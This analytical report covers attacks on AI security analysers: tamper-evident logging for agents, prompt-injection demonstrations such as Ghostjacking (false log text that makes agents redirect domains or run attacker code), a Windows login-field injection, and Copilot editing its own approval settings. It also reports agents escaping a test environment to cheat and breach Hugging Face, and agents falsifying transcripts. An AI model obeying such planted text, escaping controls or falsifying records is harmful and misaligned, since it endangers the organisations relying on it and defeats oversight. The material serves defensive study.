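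Nitro-R, a variant by Zhao and colleagues, reduces the load by dropping repeated entries before signing. It removed 88% of entries in the stress tests and 50% in the ordinary tests. A detector that counts repetitions would therefore undercount. Zhao and colleagues recommend the full version for critical infrastructure and other systems that need complete logs.

### What to record about an AI agent

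A log of system calls can show that the utility's AI analyst isolated a laptop at 03:20, but not why. To reconstruct the verdict, an investigator needs more:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The log entries the model received and where they came from | Did an attacker's text reach the model? |
| The model version and a hash of the configuration | Was the analyst using the approved settings? |
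| The model's output and the tool call it proposed | Did the model choose this laptop, or did other software? |
| The result of any policy check, and any human approval | Who or what allowed the action? |
| The exact command and its result | What happened to the laptop? |

Most of these are among the eight fields in *Agent Flight Recorder*, which also records requests from one agent to another. Its fields include hashes of the agent's program and tools but don't specifically mention the model version or system prompt. The utility could add the hash of its signed manifest, which covers both.

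The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because reasoning varies between models and versions. It does have to store the output, because running the model again may give a different answer. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested this by having three models judge the same 150 cases five times each, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Repeated runs agreed on 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

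Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that logging tool calls and prompts isn't enough for long-running agents. These agents summarise their earlier work to save space, and in one benchmark the paper cites, the summaries kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. If the utility's analyst had orders never to isolate the pump controller, a summary might drop them, and a log of tool calls would show the controller being isolated but not the missing order. Shah and Kathrotia therefore also record what goes into and comes out of each summary, memory entry and restored backup. In 240 test runs with deliberate faults, these records revealed causes and violations that logs of tool calls alone had missed.

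### Who should write the record

The model shouldn't write its own record, because it may misreport what it read or why it acted. Shah and Kathrotia instead have the record written by the harness, the ordinary software that builds the prompt and runs the tools, and store it where the agent can't change it. They leave two problems open. An attacker can still avoid the record by steering the agent into doing something the harness doesn't log, and flooding the harness with events may overflow it.

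Jing divides the work further, between a planner that proposes an action, a policy gate that decides whether to allow it, an executor that carries it out, and an auditor that reviews the ledger in which the software records each decision and action. The gate, its rules and the ledger are outside the agent's reach. Each approval covers the exact bytes of the file to be run and works only once. These two conditions were added after tests showed that an agent could swap a file after approval or reuse an old approval.

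In a benchmark of 313 cases, 98.3% of attacks succeeded when the agent acted directly, compared with 7.7% with the full system. Without the system's sandbox, an operating-system restriction on what the agent's programs can reach, the rate was 30.8%. The full system also blocked 11.1% of legitimate tasks. The 7.7% figure is based partly on a model of how the sandbox behaves. Running 66 of the attacks on the real system gave almost the same rate, but the results for individual attacks often differed.

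Jing's ledger also lost records without any attack. When two processes wrote to it at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight, the loss rose to 31.32%. The software gave no warning and skipped damaged lines when reading the ledger. An auditor might therefore find no record of approval for an action that somebody had approved. *Agent Flight Recorder* avoids simultaneous writes by sending all events through a single writer. Giving each process its own log, as Nitro does for each core, might also work.

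### What a blockchain adds

*Agent Flight Recorder* groups events into batches and publishes a hash of each batch on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many independent computers. The recorder added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Publishing the hashes cost $2.30 per 100,000 events at 100 events per batch. In the tests, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history and raised no false alarms.

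Sound hashes should produce perfect detection, so the result mainly shows that the software works as designed. The designers explicitly don't promise that every event reaches the recorder. When the researchers searched the structured fields for safety-check decisions, every result was relevant, compared with about one in 77 when they searched unstructured text.

An independent witness can also stop an operator from altering past log entries, but the parties to a dispute have to agree that the witness is trustworthy. According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, the advantage of a blockchain is that the parties don't need to agree on a witness beforehand. The published hashes also remain available if the operator goes out of business. The paper says a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for two organisations that already share an auditor.

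Some prior agreement is still necessary, because a reader has to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could publish two histories from two accounts and later point to the more convenient one. The blockchain also holds only hashes, so somebody has to keep the records and be willing to disclose them. The utility and the company that runs its SIEM could deal with this in their contract by naming a witness and a place to store copies, and a blockchain would then add little. A blockchain would be more useful if the analyst's actions harmed an outside organisation that had never signed such a contract.

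## Demonstrations against commercial products

Most of the attacks described so far targeted prototypes, or replicas that researchers had built for the purpose. A demonstration against a commercial product can reveal a flaw in it, but not how often the product fails in ordinary use, because the demonstrator chooses the target, the settings and usually the most successful version of the attack. A demonstration also doesn't show whether criminals use the method.

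Many people who demonstrate these attacks also sell a remedy, so their claims about how many customers are at risk and what those customers should do are worth checking. There is little reason to doubt the failure itself, because the vendor of the attacked product can usually reproduce it.

### Game text in malware

In July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product made by Cylance, which BlackBerry had recently acquired. Older antivirus programs mainly compared files with a list of known malware. Cylance's model instead scored each file using thousands of features, including pieces of text inside it.

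Skylight's researchers reverse-engineered Cylance's product and found a second step that could override the score of files resembling certain programs, including a popular video game. They thought Cylance had added this step to stop the model from blocking harmless programs by mistake. The researchers added text from the game's program file to the end of malicious files. The added text never ran, so the malware worked as before, but the product scored it as safe. Skylight reported that this worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger set of 384.

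BlackBerry Cylance replied within days that this was not a universal bypass, because it got past only one of the product's components and only in certain circumstances. Both accounts can be true, since Skylight's percentages describe the verdict on a file, and another component might still have stopped the malware when it ran. The company said it had removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering and for features with too much influence on the score. These changes went further than blocking the text of one game, but attackers can still add harmless content to a malicious file, and a model that classifies files by their content still has to weigh that content against the rest of the file.

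Text in a program can also mislead language models that inspect it. Cloudflare runs small programs for customers on its network and uses language models to look for malicious ones. In March 2026, it found programs containing text meant to sway the models. Its researchers then added similar "notices to AI", written as comments, to 100 programs they knew to be malicious or abusive, and tested seven models on them. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports that one of the cheaper models caught 90% of the programs without the notices and 67% with as few as 20. The notices worked best when they made up less than 1% of the file, which reduced detection across all the models to 53%. With more than 1,000 notices, detection by some models recovered, apparently because the repetition looked suspicious.

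File size affected detection more than the notices did. The models caught only 12% to 18% of malicious programs larger than 3 MB, whatever comments they contained. Most of such a file is ordinary library code, which can exceed what a model can process at once or make a few malicious lines hard to find. Large programs may also differ from small ones in other ways, so size may not explain the whole gap. Cloudflare ran 18,400 tests on a known set of programs, so it could report failure rates, which most demonstrations can't provide. It didn't name the models, so other organisations can't tell whether they use the same ones.

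### Ghostjacking

In August 2026, the Israeli start-up Tenet Security presented an attack called Ghostjacking at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas. It targeted AI agents that connect to other companies' products through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models access to tools and data.

In the best-known version, the attacker sends a website a request that Cloudflare's firewall will block. The field that identifies the visitor's browser contains text resembling a security scanner's report of a fault in the site's domain settings. The firewall blocks the request and logs this text word for word. When someone later asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests and fix any problems, the agent reads the false report and changes the settings to fix the supposed fault. Because these settings direct the company's web traffic and email, the change sends both to the attacker.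 The agent then reports that it has resolved the issue.

The firewall worked as intended, and the attacker needed no access to the company's systems. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the agent in the demonstration was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, which had permission to read the logs and change the domain settings. The reported 90% success rate comes from a different agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running the Sonnet 4.6 model. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes Tenet's version of the figure, "9 times out of 10". Neither article gives the number of trials. If there were only ten, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%.

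The rate also applies only when someone has asked the agent to deal with the logs and the agent has permission to change the settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* says that Tenet used the set-up Cloudflare recommends, so Tenet didn't choose unusual permissions to help the attack.

In Shah's experiment, Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command. The tools and tasks differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the wording of the attacks may account for much of the gap. Shah used a fixed set of documents, whereas Tenet describes having one AI session write attacks against another and use each refusal to work out what wording the target would accept.

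Tenet demonstrated the attack on two other products, Datadog and Sentry. Datadog collects logs and other telemetry from its customers' systems, and Sentry collects reports of software errors. Both accept data from programs running in the browsers of a website's visitors. These programs send the data with a key that anyone can find in the website's code.

| Product | Where the false text appears | What the agent did | What Tenet found on the internet |
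|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | The log of a blocked request | Redirected the company's domain | At least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable set-up |
| Datadog | A false alert | Ran the attacker's program, which stole cloud credentials | More than 2,700 exposed keys |
| Sentry | A false error report | Ran the attacker's program | Nearly 2,400 exposed keys |

The Sentry attack passed through two agents. Sentry's agent, Seer, read the false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor then acted on Seer's advice. Separating the model that reads from the model that acts gave no protection here, because nothing restricted Seer's answer.

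### How many companies are exposed

The figures in Infosecurity Magazine's report don't support its opening claim that half of Fortune 500 companies (the 500 largest in the United States by revenue) are vulnerable. According to the article, 42% of these companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, but a company is exposed only if it also has an agent that reads outsiders' text and can act on it. Tenet's Cloudflare count of 48 organisations included six confirmed Fortune 500 companies, about 1% of the list, though Tenet may have missed others. The exposed keys are also a poor measure of risk, since a company may publish a key and have no agent that reads the resulting reports.

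Tenet had stronger evidence from an earlier version of the Sentry attack, which it disclosed in June 2026 as "Agentjacking". The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. Outside the laboratory, AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. These companies had therefore given their agents enough access for the attack to work. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of companies that received the test. CPO Magazine said it was unclear whether anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

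### What the vendors could fix

Tenet reported the June attack to Sentry on 3 June. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It also added a filter for one specific string. The filter stops that version of the attack, but an attacker can reword the text to get around it.

In June, Tenet also told Cloudflare and Datadog about their parts of Ghostjacking. Tenet said in a statement to SC Media that everything fixable had been fixed before the talk, and that the platforms acknowledged they couldn't close the remaining weakness at their end. This is Tenet's account of their position, and neither SC Media nor SecurityWeek quotes a reply from either company.

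The position is reasonable for the logs. Investigators need to see what a blocked visitor sent, and an error tracker has to accept reports from visitors' browsers. But the platforms could still mark the fields that outsiders can write to and make AI agents' connections read-only by default, though customers decide what else their agents may do.

Tenet released a free tool, agent-jackstop, that blocks an agent's outgoing network connections by default, requires a person to approve every command and stops the agent's commands from reading stored credentials. Blocking outgoing connections should defeat the Datadog and Sentry attacks, which require the agent to download the attacker's program. It may not defeat the Cloudflare attack, because the agent changes the domain settings through a connection its owner has allowed. The simplest remedy for that attack is to deny the agent that reviews the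 logs permission to change the settings.

Tenet nevertheless says "the real fix" is software that watches an agent and stops it before it acts. Tenet has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since SecurityWeek describes its business as protecting organisations from rogue agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the launch of that business in June. Monitoring could catch harmful actions that nobody had thought to forbid, but it would have to distinguish a malicious change to the domain settings from a legitimate one.

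Tenet also found a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Desktop. A malicious document could carry an access token from the attacker's own environment. Claude Desktop's network restrictions accepted the token, which let the attacker send the victim's data out. Tenet says Anthropic patched the flaw before the talk without issuing a public vulnerability number. This flaw has a more definite remedy than dishonest advice in a log entry, because a program can check whether a token belongs to the environment where it is used but has no comparable way to check whether advice is honest.

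### A false address in a login summary

Ghostjacking makes an agent act, but planted text can also misdirect a person. LevelBlue, which sells managed SIEM services, describes a test by its SpiderLabs team that used failed Windows logins. When a login fails, Windows records the username and domain that the visitor supplied.

Windows recorded all 240 characters when the tester entered 120 in each of two fields. He had expected little room for planted text, because the documentation he found limited usernames to 20 characters. He then used the fields to tell a language model to replace the source address and computer name in its summary and not mention the change. The model complied, naming a payroll computer as the source and recommending an investigation of the false address, although other fields of the same event contained the true address and name. If this happened at the utility, staff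 might spend the night examining an uncompromised payroll computer while the attack continued elsewhere.

LevelBlue at first withheld this test while it worked with an unnamed vendor, which it later identified as Microsoft. Microsoft's part in the test was the Windows event, not a product that summarised it. The summary came from a model that LevelBlue doesn't name, given a short, general prompt to help security analysts and summarise logs. The tester asked about the long username and domain fields in case Microsoft had overlooked them, and Microsoft decided that the issue didn't meet its published threshold for immediate servicing.

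That decision does not settle whether an AI analyst can safely read these events. A strict 20-character limit would make this attack harder, but attackers could use longer fields in other logs. The published result is a single example, so it does not establish a success rate.

The summary's software could prevent this error by copying the address and computer name directly from the event and letting the model write only the commentary. Cloudflare (2026) describes a commercial service with a similar division, in which ordinary software collects the evidence, and AI agents analyse it and make recommendations to human analysts. Planted text could still influence the analysis, but a person could check the analysis against evidence that the model hadn't rewritten.

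Seymour, who works at Salesforce, set out to test which of the fields that reach a production SIEM can carry text that steers the agents reading it. In the abstract of his DEF CON poster, he lists denial of analysis, suppressed detections, decoy investigations like the one in the payroll example, and tool calls directed by the attacker as possible effects. He says he will separate the realistic effects from the theoretical ones, but the abstract contains no results.

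### Agents that can change their own settings

An attacker who changes an agent's configuration can affect every later investigation, while text planted in a log may affect only one. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ghostjacking could also leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, memory and tools. Researchers have found several products in which outsiders could change these settings or the agent program itself.

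In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a flaw in the permission settings of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant (CVE-2025-53773). Copilot could edit files in a project without approval, including the file that controlled whether it needed approval to run commands. Planted text could therefore make Copilot switch off the approval step and then run a harmful command.

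Microsoft fixed the flaw in its August 2025 security updates. The fix closed this route to running commands, but the model may still follow planted text. That matters less if the model can't change its own permissions, because a person still has a chance to refuse the command.

The same month, the security company Check Point disclosed a weakness in how Cursor handled tool definitions (CVE-2025-54136). Projects can include a file that lists external tools and the commands that start them. Cursor asked the user to approve each tool once, then continued to trust it even if somebody changed the command. An attacker who could edit a shared project could exploit this without deceiving the model, by adding a harmless tool, waiting for a colleague to approve it and then replacing its command with a malicious one.

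Cursor 1.3 asks for approval again whenever the definition changes. This removes the cause of the flaw, because approval now applies to a particular command rather than just a name. Jing's experimental system has a similar safeguard. A user can still approve a malicious change without reading it, particularly if the requests come often.

The program that runs the agent needs protection as well. *Discovering and exploiting a remote code execution vulnerability in OpenCode (GHSA-632h-h47v-g4x4)* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenCode, another coding agent. OpenCode can run a service on the user's computer that accepts requests from other programs, including requests to upgrade OpenCode to a particular version. If the user visited a malicious web page while a vulnerable version of the service was running, the page could send it an upgrade request that pointed to the attacker's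 software. The computer would then install that software and run its code.

Approval settings for the model would not have helped, because the request went straight to the upgrade service. Rejecting requests from web pages would block this attack, but other programs on the computer might still be able to request a malicious package. Accepting only signed releases, as The Update Framework does, would address the more basic problem that the service let whoever sent the request choose what to install.

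## Reported incidents

Accounts of real attacks come from the organisations attacked, investigators, and companies that sell security products. Attackers have reached all four points (training data, live inputs, configuration and stored logs), but few of the analysers they attacked were AI systems. In the table, "partly" means that the products combine learned models with ordinary rules.

| Case | What the attacker interfered with | Was the analyser an AI system? | How the attack came to light |
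|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Sensor readings | No | An antivirus company examined a customer's computer that kept restarting |
| Ransomware groups, 2025–26 | Sensors on computers | Partly | The attackers demanded money |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Training data | Yes | Google saw bursts of false reports |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Possibly training data | Partly | Researchers noticed an odd rise in one ransomware family |
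| SolarWinds, 2020 | Configuration | Partly | A security company investigated its own break-in |
| Grok, 2025 | Configuration | A chatbot, not an analyser | Users saw irrelevant answers |
| Salt Typhoon, reported in 2025 | Stored logs | No | US officials had earlier found the group on federal networks |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Nothing in the analyser, as far as anyone knows | Yes | The company's AI triage flagged it |

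### Replayed readings at Natanz

Stuxnet was a worm designed to damage gas centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains how it worked, based on the code and what was known about the plant. Because the centrifuges often broke down, Iran had built a protection system that closed valves to isolate a failing centrifuge and released gas when the pressure in the others rose too high.

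Stuxnet's older and more complex attack routine infected the controllers of this system, each of which handled up to 984 centrifuges. The malicious code intercepted the electrical signals that the controller's normal program received from the pressure sensors and sent to the valves. It passed the signals on unaltered until certain conditions in the plant triggered the attack. Then it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop, so the control room's screens showed a normal process. Communications of the ACM calls the replay one of the worm's most devious moves, because it left the operators oblivious. Secret watermarks in a controller's commands are meant to expose this kind of replay.

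The analysers in this incident were the protection system, the screens and the people watching them. An AI anomaly detector that read data from the same controllers would have received the same recording, although it might have detected that the values repeated exactly every 21 seconds.

The operators were also used to failures. Their screens showed an isolated centrifuge as a grey dot, and two such dots appear in an official photograph from 2008. Langner thinks the dots must have looked normal to the operators. If so, a few extra breakdowns might not have worried anyone even without the replay.

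The code is good evidence of what the attackers intended, but not of what happened. Langner calls the outcome unclear, because nobody has published how many controllers were infected, and the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had another cause. He also reports that someone submitted a sample of the early version to VirusTotal, the public malware-scanning service, in 2007. No antivirus company understood it at the time.

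### Ransomware groups that switch off sensors

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual laptops and servers, records what programs do, and often blocks the ones that look harmful. CrowdStrike's Falcon, the product behind the accidental crashes of July 2024, is one example. Ransomware groups, which encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment, now commonly use tools called EDR killers to stop this software before encrypting the files.

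Many EDR killers rely on a method called "bring your own vulnerable driver". The intruder, who already has administrator rights, installs a genuine driver with a known flaw and uses the flaw to act inside the operating system's kernel, where the EDR software can no longer protect itself. Windows accepts the driver because its manufacturer signed it. The intruder doesn't need to know anything about the detector's model.

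Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (2026) reports a finding by Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, that disabling endpoint detection and response (EDR) software had gone from a specialist skill to standard practice among leading ransomware groups by the second quarter of 2026. Apostol (2026), in *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats*, summarises a similar finding from Kaspersky. Huntress' *2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) lists the methods Huntress observed, including vulnerable drivers and ordinary commands that disable Windows Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program.

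The number of ransomware attacks is uncertain. According to Techzine, the security company NCC Group counted 7,900 incidents in 2025. ITWeb reports that ESET, another security company, found a rise of more than 2,600 cases, or 50%, over 2024. Yet Kaspersky found that the share of organisations affected by ransomware fell in every region. Both trends could be real, since the figures measure different things. ESET warns that the websites where criminals name their victims give a biased picture, because they list only victims who refused to pay. If more victims refuse, the lists grow even without an increase in attacks.

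Huntress found that ransomware made up 5% of the incidents it handled in 2025, although the number of ransomware attacks rose. A method that is standard among ransomware groups can therefore be absent from most intrusions.

Switching off a sensor can alert the defender. ESET's spokesperson told ITWeb that an EDR killer usually means a more severe attack is coming, most likely ransomware. The utility's staff might have some warning before the encryption began if their SIEM raised an alarm whenever a server's sensor stopped reporting. Halcyon's researchers say that switching off sensors leaves defenders less time to react, so staff would have to see the alarm quickly.

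Attackers can also work from a device that has no monitoring software. The SANS Institute describes a case in which attackers launched ransomware from an unpatched webcam on a company's network. S-RM, which investigated the attack, reported in March 2025 that endpoint detection and response (EDR) software had already blocked the group's ransomware on a server. The group then used the webcam, which couldn't run it, to encrypt files on other machines over the network.

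### False reports to Gmail and altered files on VirusTotal

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users marking messages as "spam" or "not spam". In 2018, Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that some of the most advanced spammers regularly tried to skew the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

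Bursztein gives the clearest first-hand account of attackers trying to poison a working detector. The spammers wanted the filter to let spam through, whereas the attacker in the SpamBayes experiment made it block legitimate mail. The account establishes that the spammers made these attempts, but Bursztein doesn't report how much extra spam reached inboxes as a result.

He recommended limiting how much any one user or internet address can contribute to the training data, comparing each new model with the previous one before releasing it, and keeping a fixed set of test cases that every new model must classify correctly. These measures work best against large, sudden attempts like the four he described. A spammer who sent a few false reports a day from many old accounts would look much more like ordinary users changing their minds, so the figure of "at least four" includes only attempts big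 enough to notice.

The evidence of poisoning through VirusTotal is less certain. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual increase in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had appeared on a malware-sharing service within a short time. They contained the same text, had the same compilation time, and shared 74% to 98% of their code. The researchers concluded that somebody had turned one file into many variants using a program that rewrites code automatically. Some variants didn't run, but security products still classified them as the same ransomware.

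MITRE, a US research organisation, lists the case as "VirusTotal Poisoning" in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI. A classifier trained on the ransomware variants might learn to associate harmless or broken code with ransomware. But nobody identified who submitted the variants or showed that a detector had become less accurate. The submitter could have been testing the rewriting program without meaning to poison anything.

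In August 2015, Reuters reported that Microsoft's antivirus software had quarantined a legitimate printer file on many customers' computers in 2013. A Microsoft manager found that someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the file. Microsoft had correctly labelled the copy as malicious, and its software then treated the original as malicious too because the two looked so similar. His team later found thousands of good files altered in the same way. Reuters also published former employees' accusations against a rival antivirus company, which denied them.

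This wasn't purely an attack on machine learning, because antivirus products at the time relied heavily on file similarity and on one another's verdicts. But it worked by corrupting the examples that detectors used to learn what counted as malicious. Microsoft discovered it because customers complained about their printers. They would have had no such complaints if the altered files had made malware look harmless.

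### Disabled security services and a changed prompt

Intruders whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service added a backdoor to SolarWinds' Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. They added it while SolarWinds was building Orion, so the company signed the corrupted version and sent it out as a normal update in 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, though the intruders went on to break into far fewer of them.

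According to Microsoft's analyses, the backdoor checked each computer for a long list of security tools. If it found certain tools, it stayed inactive. For others, it changed a Windows setting so that they would not start after the next restart. When the intruders later moved through a network by hand, they disabled security services on a machine before accessing it. They also turned off Windows event logging before periods of intensive activity and turned it back on afterwards.

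Restoring the setting makes the change much harder to find. If the utility checked its servers' logging settings every night, it would miss a server that stopped recording from 14:00 to 14:20. It would need either a continuous check or a second system that detected gaps in the events from that server. The security company FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020 through a different kind of record, the registration of a new phone to an employee's account, which it noticed while investigating a break-in at its own offices.

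The best-documented unauthorised change to a language model's system prompt affected a chatbot, xAI's Grok. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone, whom it didn't name, had bypassed its usual review early that morning and changed the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, to publish its prompts, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

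The Grok case shows only that a person inside a large AI company could make such a change, because Grok was not assessing the security of another system. Users noticed within hours because the answers were public and absurd. A similar change to the utility's AI analyst could go unnoticed for much longer, because only a few employees would read its verdicts.

### Records erased from telephone networks

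Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers, linked by the US government to China, who broke into American telecommunications companies. Cisco, which made some of the companies' equipment, reported in February 2025 that the group had mostly used stolen login details and in one case had kept its access for more than three years.

The intruders routinely cleared the records of logins and typed commands on the devices they used. They had also written a program that captured network traffic through a chain of intermediate machines and tried to clear the logs and impair logging at each step. An investigator who found traces of the program on the last machine would then struggle to work out where the intruder had come from. Cisco could not establish in every case how the group obtained its first login details.

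Logs can also disappear by accident. OpenAI (2026) reports that in February 2026 its engineers moved part of its service for software developers to a new system and left out one setting, so the new system discarded audit-log events. OpenAI learned of the problem from a customer, because an unrelated fault had disrupted its monitoring and it had no alarm for a fall in the number of events. An intruder who removed the same setting could have caused the same loss, and OpenAI's monitoring would have been no more likely to detect it.

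### AI-assisted forensics at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and the agents escaped from the test environment in an attempt to cheat. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and reconstruct it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to language models that sort the company's security telemetry. The connection between several signals revealed the intrusion. This is a rare public example of an AI analyser catching a serious attack, although the agents had already spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day.

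Hugging Face then tried to analyse the agents' recorded actions with leading models hosted by other companies. The records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face's agents analysed more than 17,000 events in hours, which the company says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, including the passwords and keys in it, inside the company.

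An analyser can therefore become unavailable just when an organisation needs it, even though nobody has attacked it and its settings are correct. The contents of the evidence were enough to cause the refusals. Testing the analyser on ordinary logs would not have revealed the problem, because these contain few attack commands. Hugging Face recommends that, before an incident, organisations choose and check a model they can run on their own computers. It adds that its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Following the recommendation is easier for an AI company than for a water utility, which may not have suitable hardware or anyone who knows how to run the model.

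The refusals affected the investigation, not the original detection. They were obvious, so the staff knew they needed another model. If a model had analysed only part of the evidence and given no warning, the resulting timeline might have looked complete.

### How complete the Hugging Face records are

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published eleven days after the first disclosure, covers about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The company's interactive replay gives the exact count as 17,613. These are the actions the company could recover, and nobody knows how many the agents took in total.

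*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which reproduces long extracts from the company's account, reports that the agents had taken over a third party's computing environment and used it as their base. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face obtained "some of the agent logs" from this base and matched them with logs from its own platform. It decoded most of the payloads, which the agents had encrypted and split into pieces. Its first disclosure had mentioned the "full attacker action log", which probably meant all of the log that the company had.

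Much of the reconstruction therefore depends on records from a machine that the attacker controlled. Hugging Face's own logs can confirm actions that left traces on its platform, but the timeline would omit any action missing from both sets of records.

SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026) supports parts of the account. It describes two public storage areas where the agents left tools and stolen files. Researchers listed 544 items there and retrieved 510 without using either company's internal logs. The uploads cover about eight and a half hours of a roughly 108-hour campaign, so they provide an independent check on only a small part of it.

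Stolen credentials provided the strongest link between the two companies' evidence. In its technical report, OpenAI says its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its investigation, and had also seen the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. These details matched OpenAI's records, and neither company could have altered the other's records.

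OpenAI's records also have gaps. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) warn that their data missed a small fraction of the activity and that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. They also warn that they had to rely heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

More complete logs might not have prevented the intrusion. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. The staff on call traced it to a hacking evaluation and decided that they didn't need to stop the test. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected server offline and fixed some of its weaknesses. Hacking evaluations resumed two days later, however, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found a different flaw.

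### Whether attackers disable more often than they poison

Published cases of attackers switching off sensors or erasing logs far outnumber those of poisoning. In November 2023, the security company Sophos reported on 232 of its investigations from January 2022 to June 2023. Logs were missing in 42% of them, and attackers had disabled or wiped the logs in 82% of those cases, or about 34% of all the investigations. There is no comparable percentage for poisoning, only individual accounts such as Google's.

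These percentages depend on which cases a company sees. Sophos (2026) found more network breaches than ransomware, and attributed this largely to the mix of services behind the data. Continuous monitoring for customers supplied 69% of the cases and emergency investigations 31%. Monitoring can catch an intruder before any files are encrypted, whereas organisations tend to ask for an emergency investigation after the damage is done. Sophos could therefore report a different most common attack the following year just because more customers had bought monitoring.

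The largest collection of AI incidents is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to @IT (2026), a Japanese technology site, it held about 9,900 entries for the two years to August 2026. About 240 of these, or roughly 2%, involved attacks on AI systems, and only some of those attacks had confirmed damage.

The 2% is a share of the database's entries, not of AI systems. The database collects press reports about every kind of AI problem, including discrimination and malfunctions, so the percentage would fall if newspapers wrote more about discrimination. It has no category for attacks on AI, and the article's author classified the entries himself. None of the cases the article describes involved an AI system used for security operations. In most of them, attackers used familiar methods, such as abusing permissions or corrupting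 a supplier's software, to target what the AI could read or do rather than the model itself.

Attackers probably do disable detectors more often than they poison them. An intruder with administrator rights can stop a sensor in seconds, and one tool may work on several products. To poison a detector, an attacker needs access to the training data and some knowledge of the detector, then has to wait for it to retrain, and the attack may still fail. A ransomware group that needs only a few undetected hours has little use for poisoning. It is more useful to spammers, who can't log in to Google's servers but can open email accounts and press "not spam", and who will still be sending spam after the next retraining. A spy who hopes to stay in a network for years might also find poisoning worth the effort, since a disabled sensor may attract attention.

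But the published cases probably exaggerate the difference. Ransomware victims learn of the attack from the ransom demand, and investigators looking for the cause then find the stopped sensor or the empty log. Successful poisoning gives no such warning because, as @IT points out, a manipulated AI system still runs as designed and returns no error.

Nobody knows what share of attacks victims discover and report, so published cases can't show how large the true difference is between how often attackers disable sensors and how often they poison detectors. Suppose that in one year attackers disable sensors at 1,000 organisations and poison detectors at 500. If victims discover and report 90% of the disabled sensors but only 2% of the poisoned detectors, there will be 900 reports of disabled sensors and 10 of poisoned detectors. Disabling would seem 90 times as common as poisoning when it was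 only twice as common.

Even a victim who discovers a missed attack may not suspect poisoning, because detectors miss attacks for many ordinary reasons, such as old training data, a badly chosen threshold or a mislabelled file. To show that poisoning was responsible, an investigator would have to find the corrupted records in the original training data, retrain the detector without them and check whether it then caught the attack. To show that the corruption was deliberate, the investigator would also need to know who supplied the records. The customer usually has none of the data or information this requires. The vendor may have it, but has little commercial reason to announce that its detector was trained on data corrupted by an attacker.

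A record of a detector's failures would allow later comparisons. @IT recommends recording both what a detector catches and the conditions under which it misses things, citing an AI system at a public swimming area that failed to detect a drowning because of a blind spot. If the utility kept such a record for each version of its detector, a sudden group of misses involving the same address or file type would at least give an investigator a starting point.

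## Laws, standards and official guidance

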